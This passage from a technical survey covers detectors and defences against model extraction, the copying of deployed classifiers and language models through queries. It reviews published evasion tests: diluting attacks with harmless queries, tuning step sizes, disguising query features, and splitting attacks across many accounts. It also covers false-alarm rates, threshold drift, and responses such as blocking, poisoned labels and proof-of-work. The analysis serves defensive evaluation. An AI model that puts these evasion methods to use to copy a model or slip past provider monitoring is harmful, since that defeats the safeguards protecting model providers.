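An attacker can evade any account-level detector by sending almost no queries, so evasion alone means little. A useful test measures what the attacker must give up to evade detection, such as money for extra queries, effort to open extra accounts, or the quality of the copy. It should report all of these, because an attacker will accept whichever loss matters least to them.

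Suppose an attack needs 3,600 useful queries. The attacker might hide them among 14,400 harmless ones, spread them over 60 accounts, or perturb the seeds differently and accept a copy that agrees with the original model 80% of the time instead of 90%. Testing only the first option would suggest that the detector makes the attack five times as expensive, even if the attacker could evade it with 60 accounts that cost almost nothing to open.

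The extra queries may not cost much. Yu and colleagues paid Microsoft's service about $1 per 1,000 queries when they tested CloudLeak, and at that price the 14,400 harmless queries would cost about $14. The extra queries are a bigger obstacle if the provider limits how many queries an account can send, or if suitable harmless images are hard to find.

Few studies of image models report detection and copy quality together for an adaptive attacker. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* does so for language-model traffic.

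### Changing the step size

Juuti and colleagues found that the Jacobian attack and T-RND can both evade PRADA, without extra queries, if the attacker picks a step size that makes the distances between queries look natural. But the step size also affects how much the substitute model learns, so they warned that the step size that best evades detection may produce a worse substitute. They did not report how much worse.

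The loss may sometimes be small. The T-RND queries that escaped PRADA on traffic signs came from the team's main extraction experiments, where T-RND produced a much better copy than the more easily detected Jacobian attack. But the two attacks differ in more than step size.

Changing the step size may help an attacker evade one detector but make another more likely to catch them. Larger steps move a query farther from its parent, which should make it harder for SEAT to match the two, but they also alter the image more, which should make it easier for SAME or VarDetect to detect. Smaller steps should have the opposite effects. The deployed model will also more often give the new image the same label as its parent, so the attacker learns less from each answer. Running both kinds of detector might leave the attacker few good step sizes, but no one seems to have tested this.

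### Mixing in harmless queries

Account-level detectors compute a statistic over many queries, so an attacker can dilute it by adding normal ones. FDINet, for example, averages its network's votes over a batch. If the network labels 30% of normal queries and 70% of attack queries as malicious, and the alarm threshold is 50%, a batch that is half normal queries scores 50% on average. With three normal queries for every attack query, the average falls to 40%. The number of normal queries an attacker must add depends on how differently the two kinds of query score and on where the provider sets the threshold.

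To evade PRADA, an attacker has to add harmless queries until the attack's spike no longer stands out in the distribution of distances. Juuti and colleagues estimated that, on MNIST, a Jacobian attacker would need 14,274 extra queries to hide 1,600 useful ones, an overhead of 890%, while T-RND would need 4,764 (300%). On traffic signs, the overhead was 620% for the Jacobian attack, 300% for T-RND and 600% for COLOR. The highest figure, 1,000%, was for the older attack of Tramèr and colleagues, which copies neural networks poorly.

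The team simulated these extra queries by choosing suitable distances and adding them directly to PRADA's list, without making images that would produce them. A real image would have to fall into the right predicted class and lie at the right distance from the images PRADA had already stored. When the team tried to make such images by adding noise, the simple methods failed. A more selective method worked for about 50 queries, after which it had to search through thousands of candidates to find one usable image. The team therefore calls its figures a lower bound, which is reasonable for this way of hiding. However, a better choice of distances might need fewer extra queries, and changing the step size requires no extra queries.

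Yao and colleagues ran a similar test on FDINet with real images. They started with 50,000 attack queries and replaced a growing share of each batch of 50 with normal images, in steps of ten percentage points, until FDINet accepted the batch. The attacker needed 128,924 additional queries to get all 50,000 Jacobian queries past the CIFAR-10 detector.

The paper gives this overhead as 357.85%, but that figure is total queries divided by useful ones. The extra queries are 258% of the useful ones. The published range of 252% to 581% needs the same correction, which gives 150% to 481% (using the lowest entry in the paper's table, 250%, instead of the 252% in its text). The coarse steps may also have made the attacker add more normal images than necessary.

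Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect with streams in which 5%, 15% or 25% of the queries came from an attack. The test also covers an account shared by several people, only some of whom are attackers. With a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect flagged every attack at 15% except one that used natural images against the traffic-sign model, which it flagged at 25%. They conclude that VarDetect raises the number of queries an attacker must send by a factor of 4 to 6.67, which is 100 divided by 25 and by 15.

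VarDetect still caught the attacks at those mixes, so evading it must take more queries. On Fashion-MNIST, it missed the attacks when 5% of queries were useful, or 20 queries in total for every useful one. A perturbed-seed attacker on that model would therefore need between 6.67 and 20 queries in total per useful one. The number also depends on how many false alarms the provider accepts.

In the FDINet and VarDetect tests, the harmless queries were genuine images of the right kind. Attackers usually perturb seeds because such images are scarce. Someone with 128,924 genuine photographs could train a good substitute using only the answers to those. For an attacker without them, finding the images is the main obstacle, so the query count understates the difficulty of the attack. Resending the same few seeds would take little effort, but a provider could easily detect exact repeats.

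### D-ADD and the value of mixed queries

Mei and colleagues tested D-ADD, which compares the features in a short window of queries with the training data and gives random labels to suspicious accounts. Their attacker mixed a few genuine images evenly into a Knockoff Nets attack, which sends unaltered images from another collection. To account for the value of the genuine images, they compared the resulting copy with one trained only on those images. If the copy trained on the mixture is worse, the attacker gains nothing by sending the other images.

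The table gives the accuracy of the copies in per cent.

| Deployed model | Genuine images | Mixed queries, no defence | Mixed queries, D-ADD | Genuine images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60 | 98.0 | 10.6 | 55.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 98.7 | 10.8 | 91.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 81.0 | 13.7 | 73.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 87.4 | 11.0 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 89.4 | 27.5 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 52.3 | 5.1 | 9.7 |
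| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 61.7 | 14.0 | 33.2 |

D-ADD passed in every case. The CIFAR-10 attacker got a copy with 36.3% accuracy from 500 genuine images alone, and adding the rest of the attack reduced the copy's accuracy to 11.0%.

However, these mixes contained few genuine images. Mei and colleagues assumed that such images are scarce and limited them to about 10% of the number of other queries, or 1% for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A D-ADD window for CIFAR-10 holds 16 queries, so on average it contained at most one or two genuine images. In the VarDetect test, by contrast, 75% to 95% of the queries were harmless. Heavier mixing might work better, since the mixed copy for CIFAR-10 improved from 11.0% to 27.5% when the attacker had ten times as many genuine images.

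Mei and colleagues also calculated a limit on how many queries can escape detection. If a window passes only when at least x% of its queries look genuine, and the attacker has H genuine-looking images to use once each, the limit is roughly 100H/x queries. With 500 images and a 20% requirement, that is 2,500 queries. A window of only three queries would lower the limit to 1,500, because each genuine-looking image would then let through only two other queries instead of four.

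Perturbed seeds could weaken this limit. They start as genuine images, so some may look genuine to D-ADD and increase H. Mei and colleagues did not test perturbed seeds.

### Disguising the queries themselves

An attacker can also try to make each query look less suspicious. Yao and colleagues tested this against FDINet with an attack they call Feature Correction. The attacker has a few of the deployed model's training images and a public pretrained network, and adjusts each query so that its features in that network resemble those of a training image.

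Feature Correction hardly helped attackers who used perturbed seeds. FDINet detected 90.3% to 91.6% of the adjusted Jacobian batches on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.9% for unadjusted batches of 50. On traffic signs, detection of T-RND fell from 90.4% to 84.5%. Feature Correction helped attackers who used natural images much more. For Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10, detection fell from 80.3% to 51.3% with one public network and 32.1% with another. FDINet missed most of the attack in the second case, though Yao and colleagues call the decrease slight. They do not report how good the copies were after the adjustment. An attacker whose network resembled the deployed model more closely might do better.

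Pal and colleagues gave their attacker full access to VarDetect's encoder. The attacker used the encoder's gradients to move MNIST queries towards the region for normal images, with up to 5,000 steps and step sizes from 0.0001 to 1, but every attempt failed.

This experiment doesn't establish that VarDetect can resist an attacker with this much access, because a better search might succeed. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 5,000 steps of 0.001 are enough to turn any image into any other, including a genuine digit that VarDetect accepts. The search could therefore have reached an accepted image, but it failed to find one.

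History-based detectors face a related problem if the attacker can make connected queries look unrelated. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) introduced a general strategy for doing this, query blinding, and reported that their nearest-neighbour detector remained secure against it. But they tested the detector against attackers searching for adversarial examples. An extraction attacker doesn't need the answer for one particular image, so may be freer to change the queries.

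### Why the published costs cannot be ranked

SEAT counts similar pairs of queries in an account and cancels the account if this raises an alarm. Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021) report in *SEAT* that the detector makes extraction 3.8 to 16 times more expensive, even for adaptive attackers. Because SEAT cancels accounts, this expense may be measured by the number of accounts an attacker needs.

| Detector | Published figure | What it counts | Extra queries per useful one | What the test established |
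|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 300% to 1,000% | extra queries as a share of useful ones | 3 to 10 | estimated cost of evasion, using simulated distances |
| FDINet | 252% to 581% | all queries as a share of useful ones | 1.5 to 4.8 | number of normal images needed before batches of 50 passed |
| VarDetect | 4 to 6.67 times | all queries per useful one | 3 to 5.7 | mixes that VarDetect still detected |
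| SEAT | 3.8 to 16 times | cost of extraction, possibly in accounts | – | cost for attackers who adapt |
| D-ADD | 11.0% against 36.3% | accuracy of the copy with mixed queries and with genuine images only (CIFAR-10, 500 images) | – | whether light mixing benefits the attacker |

The first three rows aren't comparable even when converted to the same unit. PRADA's figures are for evasion using distances that no one turned into images, FDINet's are for evasion using real images, and VarDetect's are for attacks that failed to evade it. The ranges also cover different attacks. PRADA's upper end comes from an attack that starts with random pixels, and FDINet's comes from DaST, a data-free attack on the face model. For T-RND alone, the overhead was about 3 extra queries per useful one with PRADA and between 1.8 and 4 with FDINet, so which detector adds more overhead depends on the dataset.

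The detectors are also hard to compare because their thresholds differ. With almost any detector, a provider can make evasion harder by choosing a stricter threshold and accepting more false alarms. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* describes the same difficulty in comparing attacks. More than 40 works study how to copy the behaviour of image classifiers, but their attackers differ so much in knowledge and capabilities that a fair comparison is hard. Ranking the detectors would require running them all on the same model, with the same seeds and false-alarm rate, and then measuring how good the attackers' copies are.

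### Attacks spread over many accounts

An attacker can avoid most of these drawbacks by using more accounts and stopping each one before the detector has enough queries to classify it. Every history-based detector needs a minimum number of queries per account, ranging from 50 for FDINet to just over 100 for PRADA.

PRADA detected nothing when Schwarzer and colleagues divided an attack among 100 accounts. But the attack had only 200 queries, so each account sent two, too few for PRADA to raise an alarm. The test doesn't show how many accounts a longer attack would need to evade PRADA. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues ran more informative experiments on CIFAR-10, in which each account sent a random part of a larger attack. PRADA detected nearly all perturbed-seed attackers when each account sent 500 queries, but none when each sent 100.

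Spreading queries over several accounts also separates perturbed queries that share a seed. In the earlier example for SEAT, 400 queries contained up to 600 such pairs. If the attacker distributes the queries at random over ten accounts, about one pair in ten ends up in the same account. That leaves about 60 pairs in total, or six per account, which is a hundredth of the number SEAT could find if one account had sent everything.

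Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who spreads queries over enough accounts will defeat PRADA. Mei and colleagues argue that D-ADD is less vulnerable because its window is short. They say a good copy needs 6 million queries with Knockoff Nets and 20 million with data-free attacks, which would take thousands of accounts. But in their own experiments, the Knockoff Nets attack used only 50,000 queries on CIFAR-10, which would take about 780 accounts at 64 queries each. The reduced Jacobian attack, with 3,600 queries, would take 57 accounts. Each new account's window also starts out filled with training images, which would dilute the attacker's first queries.

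Determined attackers can get thousands of accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites reports by Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, of one campaign that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and another that used more than 3,500. Those campaigns targeted language models, and it is unclear whether anyone would use that many accounts to copy an image classifier. But the smaller attacks described above would need far fewer.

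### Matching colluding accounts

Yao and colleagues gave FDINet a second test that looks for accounts controlled by the same attacker. Queries from one attack method tend to lie at similar distances from the deployed model's reference images, so FDINet compares the average distances of two accounts:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / (s √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the averages, s is the pooled standard deviation, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of queries. A large t gives a small p-value, which means two accounts with the same true average would rarely differ by so much. FDINet treats two accounts as colluding if the p-value is above 0.05.

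FDINet identified colluding accounts with more than 91% accuracy in a simulation with 100 accounts, 2 to 20 of which were colluding in each attack. It could not reliably distinguish Knockoff Nets from ActiveThief, because both attacks drew on the same image collection. Two unrelated attackers who used the same public photographs might therefore look like a single attacker.

Each simulated account sent 50,000 queries, as many as a whole attack in the other experiments. With short histories, FDINet is likely to match unrelated accounts, because a high p-value can mean either that the accounts are alike or that there is too little data to tell. Suppose s is 1 and the true averages of two unrelated accounts differ by 0.2. With 50 queries from each, t is about 1, the p-value is about 0.3 and FDINet declares a match. With 5,000 queries from each, t is about 10 and FDINet correctly separates them.

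Before matching accounts, FDINet also filters out those that look normal, so it can link accounts it already suspects but won't find those that stayed below the first detector's threshold. The published accuracy formula counts only pairs of colluding accounts, so it doesn't measure how often honest customers would be matched by mistake. That error rate could matter more in a real service with many honest customers.

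### Pooled histories and their privacy cost

A provider can also pool the queries of several accounts and search them together, as Kesarwani and colleagues did for decision trees. Khilar has since tested pooling on about a million real chatbot messages, treating each internet address as an account. Each simulated campaign spread about 1,640 queries a week across 50 accounts, or about 33 per account. Detectors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of the campaigns.

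Khilar's most robust pooled monitor summarises each account's topics as a list of numbers, y, measured relative to normal traffic. It then compares every pair of accounts a and b:

R(a, b) = (y_a · y_b) / (‖y_a‖ ‖y_b‖)

This is 1 if two accounts deviate from normal traffic in exactly the same direction, whatever the size of the deviations. The monitor sets R to 0 when a and b are the same account, so one customer with an unusual interest can't dominate the result. It then looks for a group of accounts with high values between pairs. Adding harmless queries mostly shrinks an account's deviation without changing its direction, so it hides an attack less well than it would from a monitor that also uses size.

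On Khilar's 17 held-out weeks of data, the pooled monitors caught plain campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. When half of each account's queries were ordinary messages, the monitor described above still caught 50% to 96%, while two related ones caught none. Khilar also trained small language models on the answers each campaign would have collected. Training on answers from campaigns that evaded every monitor produced at most 42% of the improvement from a detectable campaign, although this result comes from one small model and one mathematics test.

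The monitor has serious limits. The attacker controlled 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window, far more than an attacker would control in a real service. When the attacker's share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and well calibrated. Campaigns that grew slowly while the monitor was learning normal traffic reduced its detection rate from 98% to 32%.

If an honest group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, no algorithm can achieve a detection rate above α/π. With α at 1% and π at 20%, the maximum is 5%. Khilar suggests that attackers who forward real customers' requests may come close to this case. One reported campaign forwarded almost 300,000 such requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day.

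For perturbed images, a monitor that pools queries across accounts would probably look for near-duplicates instead of shared topics, since all customers of a traffic-sign classifier send traffic signs. Pooling would bring together variants of a seed sent from different accounts, but it would also produce many more accidental matches. If 100 accounts each send 500 queries, there are about 12 million pairs within accounts and 1.25 billion across the whole service. To keep the number of false matches the same, the provider would need a similarity test with about a hundredth of the error rate per pair. Honest customers may also send the same popular picture or photograph the same road sign.

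Pooling also reduces privacy, because the provider has to keep and compare data from unconnected users. Khilar warns that combining users' queries in one statistic can open side channels, which leak information indirectly. For example, if a service refuses an image because it resembles someone else's query, the refusal reveals that another customer sent something similar. Storing encodings instead of images would reduce the exposure but wouldn't prevent this kind of leak.

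Pooling could work better alongside payment or network records. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method could find 96% to 100% of the full set, although this test assumed a known campaign size and an ideal threshold. Khilar also simulated slowing down suspicious accounts at random times to see whether other accounts took over their work. This exposed every campaign that reassigned its queries, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time.

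### Scoring each query without a history

The scores from query-level detectors, such as FlowGuard and SAME, don't depend on how many accounts the attacker uses, and the provider doesn't need to compare customers with each other.

However, judging each query independently gives up the evidence that makes perturbed seeds easiest to detect, and SAME raises many false alarms on CIFAR-10 as a result. FDINet and HODA reduce such errors by combining many queries from one account, but an attacker can prevent this by dividing the queries among enough accounts. Even if the detector judges each query independently, using more accounts can help the attacker when the provider blocks an account only after several suspicious queries, as Model-Guardian does.

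### Detectors without an adaptive test

SAME has no published adaptive test. HSE combines small sub-models with a check on an account's recent queries, and Thesia and Suthar tested it only against their own attack. Schwarzer and colleagues left adaptive attacks on FlowGuard to future work and warned that an attacker could optimise queries against its density model. HODA's high detection rates were measured on attackers who did not try to avoid it. Because hardness scores are similar across architectures, an attacker might be able to predict which queries will look easy.

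An adaptive test of a detector that compares models must measure whether an attacker can still train a good copy using only queries on which the models agree. SAME gives high scores to queries whose perturbation changes the deployed model's prediction but not the auxiliary model's. Those queries may also reveal the most about the decision boundary. If so, an attacker who avoids them would be left mainly with images whose labels the substitute could already predict. But if the disagreement comes mostly from fine patterns that the autoencoder removes, the attacker might be able to avoid it and still train a copy that is almost as good.

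A test could settle this by varying how strongly the attacker avoids disagreement. At each level, researchers would measure the share of queries the detector catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, the copy's agreement with the deployed model, and the success of adversarial examples made with the copy. They would compare these results with those from an ordinary attack using the same number of queries and from a copy trained on the seeds alone. The second comparison matters because seeds alone gave 82.9% agreement on MNIST, so an adaptive attack that escaped detection and reached 83% would have gained almost nothing from its perturbed queries.

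The result would also depend on what the attacker knows. One attacker might know only the published method and train a separate autoencoder and auxiliary model on public images, while another might have the provider's own networks. If only the second attacker succeeded, keeping the networks secret would protect the detector. If both succeeded, the provider would have to assume that anyone who had read the paper could evade it. The test should also count the candidate images that the attacker discards before sending any, since searching on the attacker's own computer doesn't add to the query bill.

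## False alarms, thresholds and responses

Most of a provider's traffic comes from honest customers, so a detector's false-alarm rate largely determines what the provider can do with its alarms.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

On CIFAR-10, a SAME threshold that catches 95% of the Jacobian attack's queries also flags 56.68% of normal ones. Suppose a service receives 10,000 queries and 1% of them come from an attack. SAME then flags 95 of the 100 attack queries and 5,611 of the 9,900 normal ones, so only about 1.7% of the flagged queries come from the attacker. In general,

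share of flags that are correct = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of attack queries in the traffic, t is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Picking queries at random would give 1%, so a flag adds little information. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, f would have to fall to about 0.96%.

A provider can reduce false alarms by choosing a stricter threshold, but it will catch fewer attack queries. In the test by Xie and colleagues with 1% attack traffic on CIFAR-10, lowering the detection rate from 95% to 90% reduced the false alarm rate from 61.20% to 46.62%. At the 90% detection rate, only 1.9% of the flags would be correct. But the AUPR in that test was about 51%, so on average across all detection rates, about half the flags were correct. Some attack queries must therefore have scored far above nearly all normal ones, and a much stricter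 threshold would catch those with few false alarms. It is unclear whether any of them were perturbed seeds, because Xie and colleagues don't name the attack.

If a provider acts on single flags, false alarms most affect the customers who use the service most. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per query and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% for a customer who sends 50 queries and 99% for one who sends 5,000. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which describes a trap for people who extract medical knowledge from a language model, therefore also measures false alarms per session, using 500 simulated sessions of 50 queries.

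### What pooling gains

Combining many weak flags from one account can make them useful, as with FDINet's votes. Out of 100 queries, SAME would flag about 57 from a normal customer, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.567 × 0.433) ≈ 5, and about 95 from an attacker, with a standard deviation of about 2. If the provider raised an alarm at 80 flags, fewer than one normal account in 100,000 would trigger it by chance, and almost every attacker would trigger it.

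This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but a customer's photographs often resemble each other. Suppose an honest customer sends ten photographs of each of ten scenes, and SAME gives the same result for every photograph of a scene. The customer still gets 57 flags on average, but the standard deviation rises to 16. Eight or more of the ten scenes trigger flags about 12% of the time, so roughly one such customer in eight would reach the alarm threshold. In general, correlation multiplies the standard deviation by

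√(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of queries and ρ is the average correlation between two flags. With 100 queries, a correlation of only 0.09 triples the standard deviation.

If SAME misses one of an attacker's perturbed queries because its seed lies far from any decision boundary, it will probably miss the other copies of that seed too. Correlated misses like these may be why FDINet did little better with larger batches.

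Pooling also can't correct a detector that consistently misclassifies one customer's queries. If a blurry camera makes SAME flag 85% of a customer's images, more queries only make the customer more likely to exceed the threshold.

Pooling also turns a query-level detector into an account-level one, so the provider again needs a record for each account, and an attacker can hide by spreading queries across many accounts.

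### Setting a threshold on normal traffic

A provider usually has plenty of normal traffic and few examples of attacks, so the standard method is to score a sample of normal traffic and set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores. With 1,000 scores and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that only ten exceed. The provider should then check the false-alarm rate on normal traffic that was not used to set the threshold.

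*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* applies this method to windows of language-model queries. The detector measures how much a window differs from past normal traffic, using the same kind of distance as VarDetect. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of the distances between 1,000 pairs of normal batches. This should give about 5% false alarms, but the measured rate was 0.3%, probably because the detector averages a new window's score over 20 comparisons, while each calibration score comes from a single pair. Averages vary less, so they exceed the threshold less often.

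In a test on five pairs of attack and normal traffic, moving the threshold to the 90th percentile raised the false alarm rate from 0% to 1.6%. It also raised the detection rate from 74.4% to 83.6% for windows in which 5% of the queries came from an attack. Window size had a much larger effect, and with windows of 100 queries instead of 1,500, the detector caught only 1.2% of these mixed windows.

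Related samples can make a calibration look more reliable than it is. As a rule of thumb, if n independent tests produce no false alarms, the true rate is probably below 3/n. Khilar saw none in 960 windows of chatbot traffic, which would suggest a rate below 0.3% if the windows were independent. But they came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week shared users and events, so Khilar counted weeks instead, which puts the limit at about 12%. PRADA also had no false alarms on MNIST and GTSRB, in a test of 3,600 chunks of queries. But those chunks came from only 30 simulated customers, so up to 10% of customers could still trigger false alarms.

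### When the threshold goes out of date

A threshold is only valid while normal traffic resembles the sample used to set it. New customers, different cameras or a change of season can change the detector's scores. Retraining the deployed model can also change them if the detector uses that model's probabilities or features. In Khilar's study, thresholds set once using data from early weeks for a 1% false-alarm rate raised alarms in 12% of later attack-free weeks.

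Even a modest rise in the false-alarm rate can make false alarms far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, ten of which belong to attackers, and uses HODA-11, the checkpoint-based detector. At its measured false-alarm rate of 0.02%, HODA-11 would flag all ten attackers and about two honest customers. If the honest customers all sent images like the STL-10 photographs, the rate would be 5.27%, and about 526 of them would be flagged. The share of alarms that are correct would fall from 83% to 2%.

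Khilar recommends recalibrating on whole past weeks, because mixing accounts from different weeks hides how ordinary users cluster around the same topics. Recalibrating on the previous eight weeks kept one detector's false alarm rate at 0.7%, but the others' rates ranged from 2.9% to 14.2%. Providers should plan for about twice the intended false alarm rate.

Regular recalibration can also let attack traffic into the calibration data. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, attack windows that make up more than 1% of the history can raise it enough that the detector accepts similar attacks. Contamination can also increase false alarms. When attack queries made up 5% of the reference traffic in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, clean windows no longer matched the reference and the false alarm rate rose to 62.7%. Khilar suggests keeping frozen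 copies of older calibration data alongside the recent data and checking how far the thresholds have moved.

### Blocking and altered answers

The simplest response is to refuse flagged queries or block the account. Refusing every query that SAME flags at the 95% setting would deny an attacker most answers, but it would also deny honest customers answers to 57 of every 100 queries. Blocking an account is worse for a customer flagged by mistake, who loses the whole service. The benefit depends on how much the attacker has already learned, and it was small for VarDetect on Fashion-MNIST.

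Altering answers keeps the service running, but a customer flagged by mistake may not notice the change. Some defences limit the damage by changing the probabilities without changing the top label. *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix* (2024) takes this approach and warns that detection produces excessive false alarms when an attacker's queries match normal data. Customers who use only the label are unaffected, but a clinic that sends scans to a doctor whenever the model's confidence is low could send the wrong ones. This approach also does little against attackers who train only on labels, as the QUEEN results showed.

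### Marking an account and poisoning its answers

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Defense Framework Against Model Extraction Attacks*, combine detection with occasional wrong labels. Their defence, AMAO, works as follows:

1. The provider trains the deployed model on adversarial examples, as in RADEP, so that the attacker needs more queries.
2. For each query, AMAO divides the model's raw scores by a temperature, as MagNet does, and flags the query if the highest resulting probability is no greater than a threshold.
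3. AMAO calculates S, the share of an account's queries that it has flagged. This needs more than about 50 queries to be reliable. If S is too high, AMAO marks the account as malicious.
4. AMAO then gives the marked account one wrong answer in every 16, replacing the most likely class with the least likely one.

In step 4, AMAO tries to pick the query with the largest gap between the highest and lowest class probabilities, because a wrong label there should harm the copy most. The queries arrive one at a time, so AMAO can't compare all 16 first. It answers about the first five correctly, then changes its answer to the next query whose gap is larger than any of theirs. If no later query has a larger gap, it changes the last answer. For large groups, this rule finds the largest gap about 37% of the time.

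An attacker could spot a wrong label by comparing the labels given to several perturbed copies of the same seed. To prevent this, AMAO reduces each image to a 64-bit fingerprint of its coarse pattern of light and dark. When a marked account sends an image whose fingerprint is similar to that of an image that received a wrong label, AMAO repeats that label, so many perturbed copies of a seed can get the same wrong label. The wrong labels also act as a watermark, since a model that reproduces them was probably trained on the account's answers.

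The same features harm honest customers who are marked by mistake. Each gets at least six wrong answers per 100 queries, mostly for images the model had classified with high confidence. Photographing the same object again may not help, because AMAO may repeat the wrong label.

Jiang and colleagues report that T-RND, CloudLeak and Knockoff Nets all produced less accurate copies against AMAO than against earlier defences that alter answers. The deployed model lost less than 3% of its accuracy, which they attribute to adversarial training, so the figure doesn't seem to include the harm to customers flagged by mistake.

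Jiang and colleagues also estimate how many normal queries an attacker would need to avoid being marked. They assume AMAO flags 80% of attack queries and marks an account when S exceeds 0.1. Attack queries could then make up at most 0.1/0.8 = 12.5% of the attacker's traffic. But this calculation leaves out false flags. If AMAO also flagged 20% of normal queries, an honest customer would have an average S of 0.2, and AMAO would mark almost everyone. A threshold of 0.5 would protect honest customers, but the attacker would then need only one normal query for each attack query, instead of seven.

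### Charging for information with proof-of-work

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, by Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, leaves every answer unchanged but makes customers solve a puzzle before receiving it. The server sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer must find an ending that makes the string's hash (a scrambled numerical summary) begin with k zeros in binary. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server can check a solution with a single hash.

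The price depends on the account's total information cost, which comes from the teacher models' votes described earlier. The defence turns this total into a puzzle in three steps:

1. A model fitted to normal traffic predicts the total for an honest customer who has sent the same number of queries.
2. The server takes the absolute difference between the two totals, x, and sets the puzzle time to aˣ, with a = 1.0075.
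3. A second model converts this time into a number of zeros.

The puzzle takes 2.1 times as long with a difference of 100 as with no difference, and 42 times as long with a difference of 500. The table shows the total time in seconds for each set of queries.

| Deployed model | Queries | Without puzzles | Honest customer | Jacobian attack | Knockoff Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 91.1 | 21,283 |
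| SVHN | 24,000 | 833.3 | 859.4 | 6,424 | 33,413 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,000 | 148.3 | 182.4 | 199.9 | 23,921 |

The puzzles made Knockoff Nets 40 to 289 times slower but hardly affected the Jacobian attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the attacker waited only seven seconds longer than an honest customer. The attack took nearly eight times as long on SVHN because the exponential formula magnified an 11% difference in information cost.

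A different measure of information may work better against perturbed seeds. Dziedzic and colleagues tried replacing the teachers' votes with the labels of the training images closest to the query in the network's last layer. This increased the time for 10,000 Jacobian queries to a CIFAR-10 model from 72 to 2,165 seconds, but on MNIST the attacker still waited no longer than an honest customer. On CIFAR-10, the entropy of the deployed model's probabilities was also about four times as high per query for the Jacobian attack as for normal traffic. Entropy takes almost no time to compute, whereas the teachers' votes increased the time to process 64 CIFAR-10 queries from 0.25 to 1.03 seconds.

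Proof-of-work doesn't make the copy less accurate if the attacker is willing to wait. Honest customers spend extra time and electricity, and those with slow devices wait longest. The paper's target was to keep an honest customer's total time below twice the normal level, and the measured increase was 3% to 23%. That range doesn't cover honest customers with unusual images, who could face much longer delays because the required work rises exponentially.

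Attackers can also shorten their puzzles by using several accounts, because puzzle length grows exponentially with an account's difference. An account with a difference of 845, like the Jacobian attacker's on SVHN, gets a puzzle about 550 times as long as the shortest one. If the attacker splits the queries evenly over ten accounts, each has a difference of about 85, and its longest puzzle is less than twice the minimum length. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the puzzle length separately for each query to prevent this, but they did not test the idea.

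### Matching the response to the error rate

The table compares the responses, using results for perturbed seeds. The rows come from different experiments, so the figures can't rank the defences.

| Response | Harm to a customer flagged by mistake | Measured effect on the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the account (VarDetect) | loses the service | accuracy fell by 9 points on Fashion-MNIST and 36 on GTSRB |
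| False probabilities (QUEEN) | unreliable confidence values | on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 64 points with probabilities and 2 with labels only |
| Wrong answers to low-confidence queries (Adaptive Misinformation) | wrong labels on unusual images | on CIFAR-10 with labels only, accuracy fell by 8 points |
| One wrong label in 16 (AMAO) | wrong labels, often on clear images | less accurate copies than with earlier defences |
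| Proof-of-work | waits longer | same accuracy, but 1.2 to 7.7 times the query time |

Delays are the only response here that a provider could reasonably use with a detector that makes as many errors as SAME does on CIFAR-10. A provider can increase the delay gradually with the score, so that a slightly suspicious query is delayed very little. Xie and colleagues tested SAME with both refusals and proof-of-work, and in both cases it disrupted normal customers less than outlier exposure or the diverse ensemble did. Blocking and wrong labels need a much lower false-alarm rate, which in practice means pooling an account's queries.

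Some honest customers will trigger alarms even when the threshold is well calibrated. In Khilar's tests, harmless groups that ran a standard mathematics benchmark on the chatbot from three or ten accounts set off the monitor in about 80% of weeks. Similarly, customers who check an image classifier's reliability with slightly altered copies of their own photographs could send queries that look just like perturbed seeds.

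Khilar therefore recommends human review before a provider acts against an account. Reviewers could handle the dozen accounts that HODA-11 flags in the earlier example, but not the roughly 570,000 flags per million queries that SAME would produce on CIFAR-10.

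## Perturbed seeds in text and language-model traffic

Researchers built most of these detectors for image classifiers, but the extraction campaigns that companies report today target language models. In what the companies call distillation, the attacker collects a language model's answers and trains another model on them. An attacker can turn a few good prompts into thousands, just as they can with a few photographs. But prompts vary in different ways from images, which affects how a detector could recognise the variants.

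### Turning one prompt into many

The simplest method is to reword a prompt without changing its meaning. Wang and Luan describe several ways to do this that people use to remove watermarks from text, including replacing single words, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. An extraction attacker could use the same methods on seed prompts.

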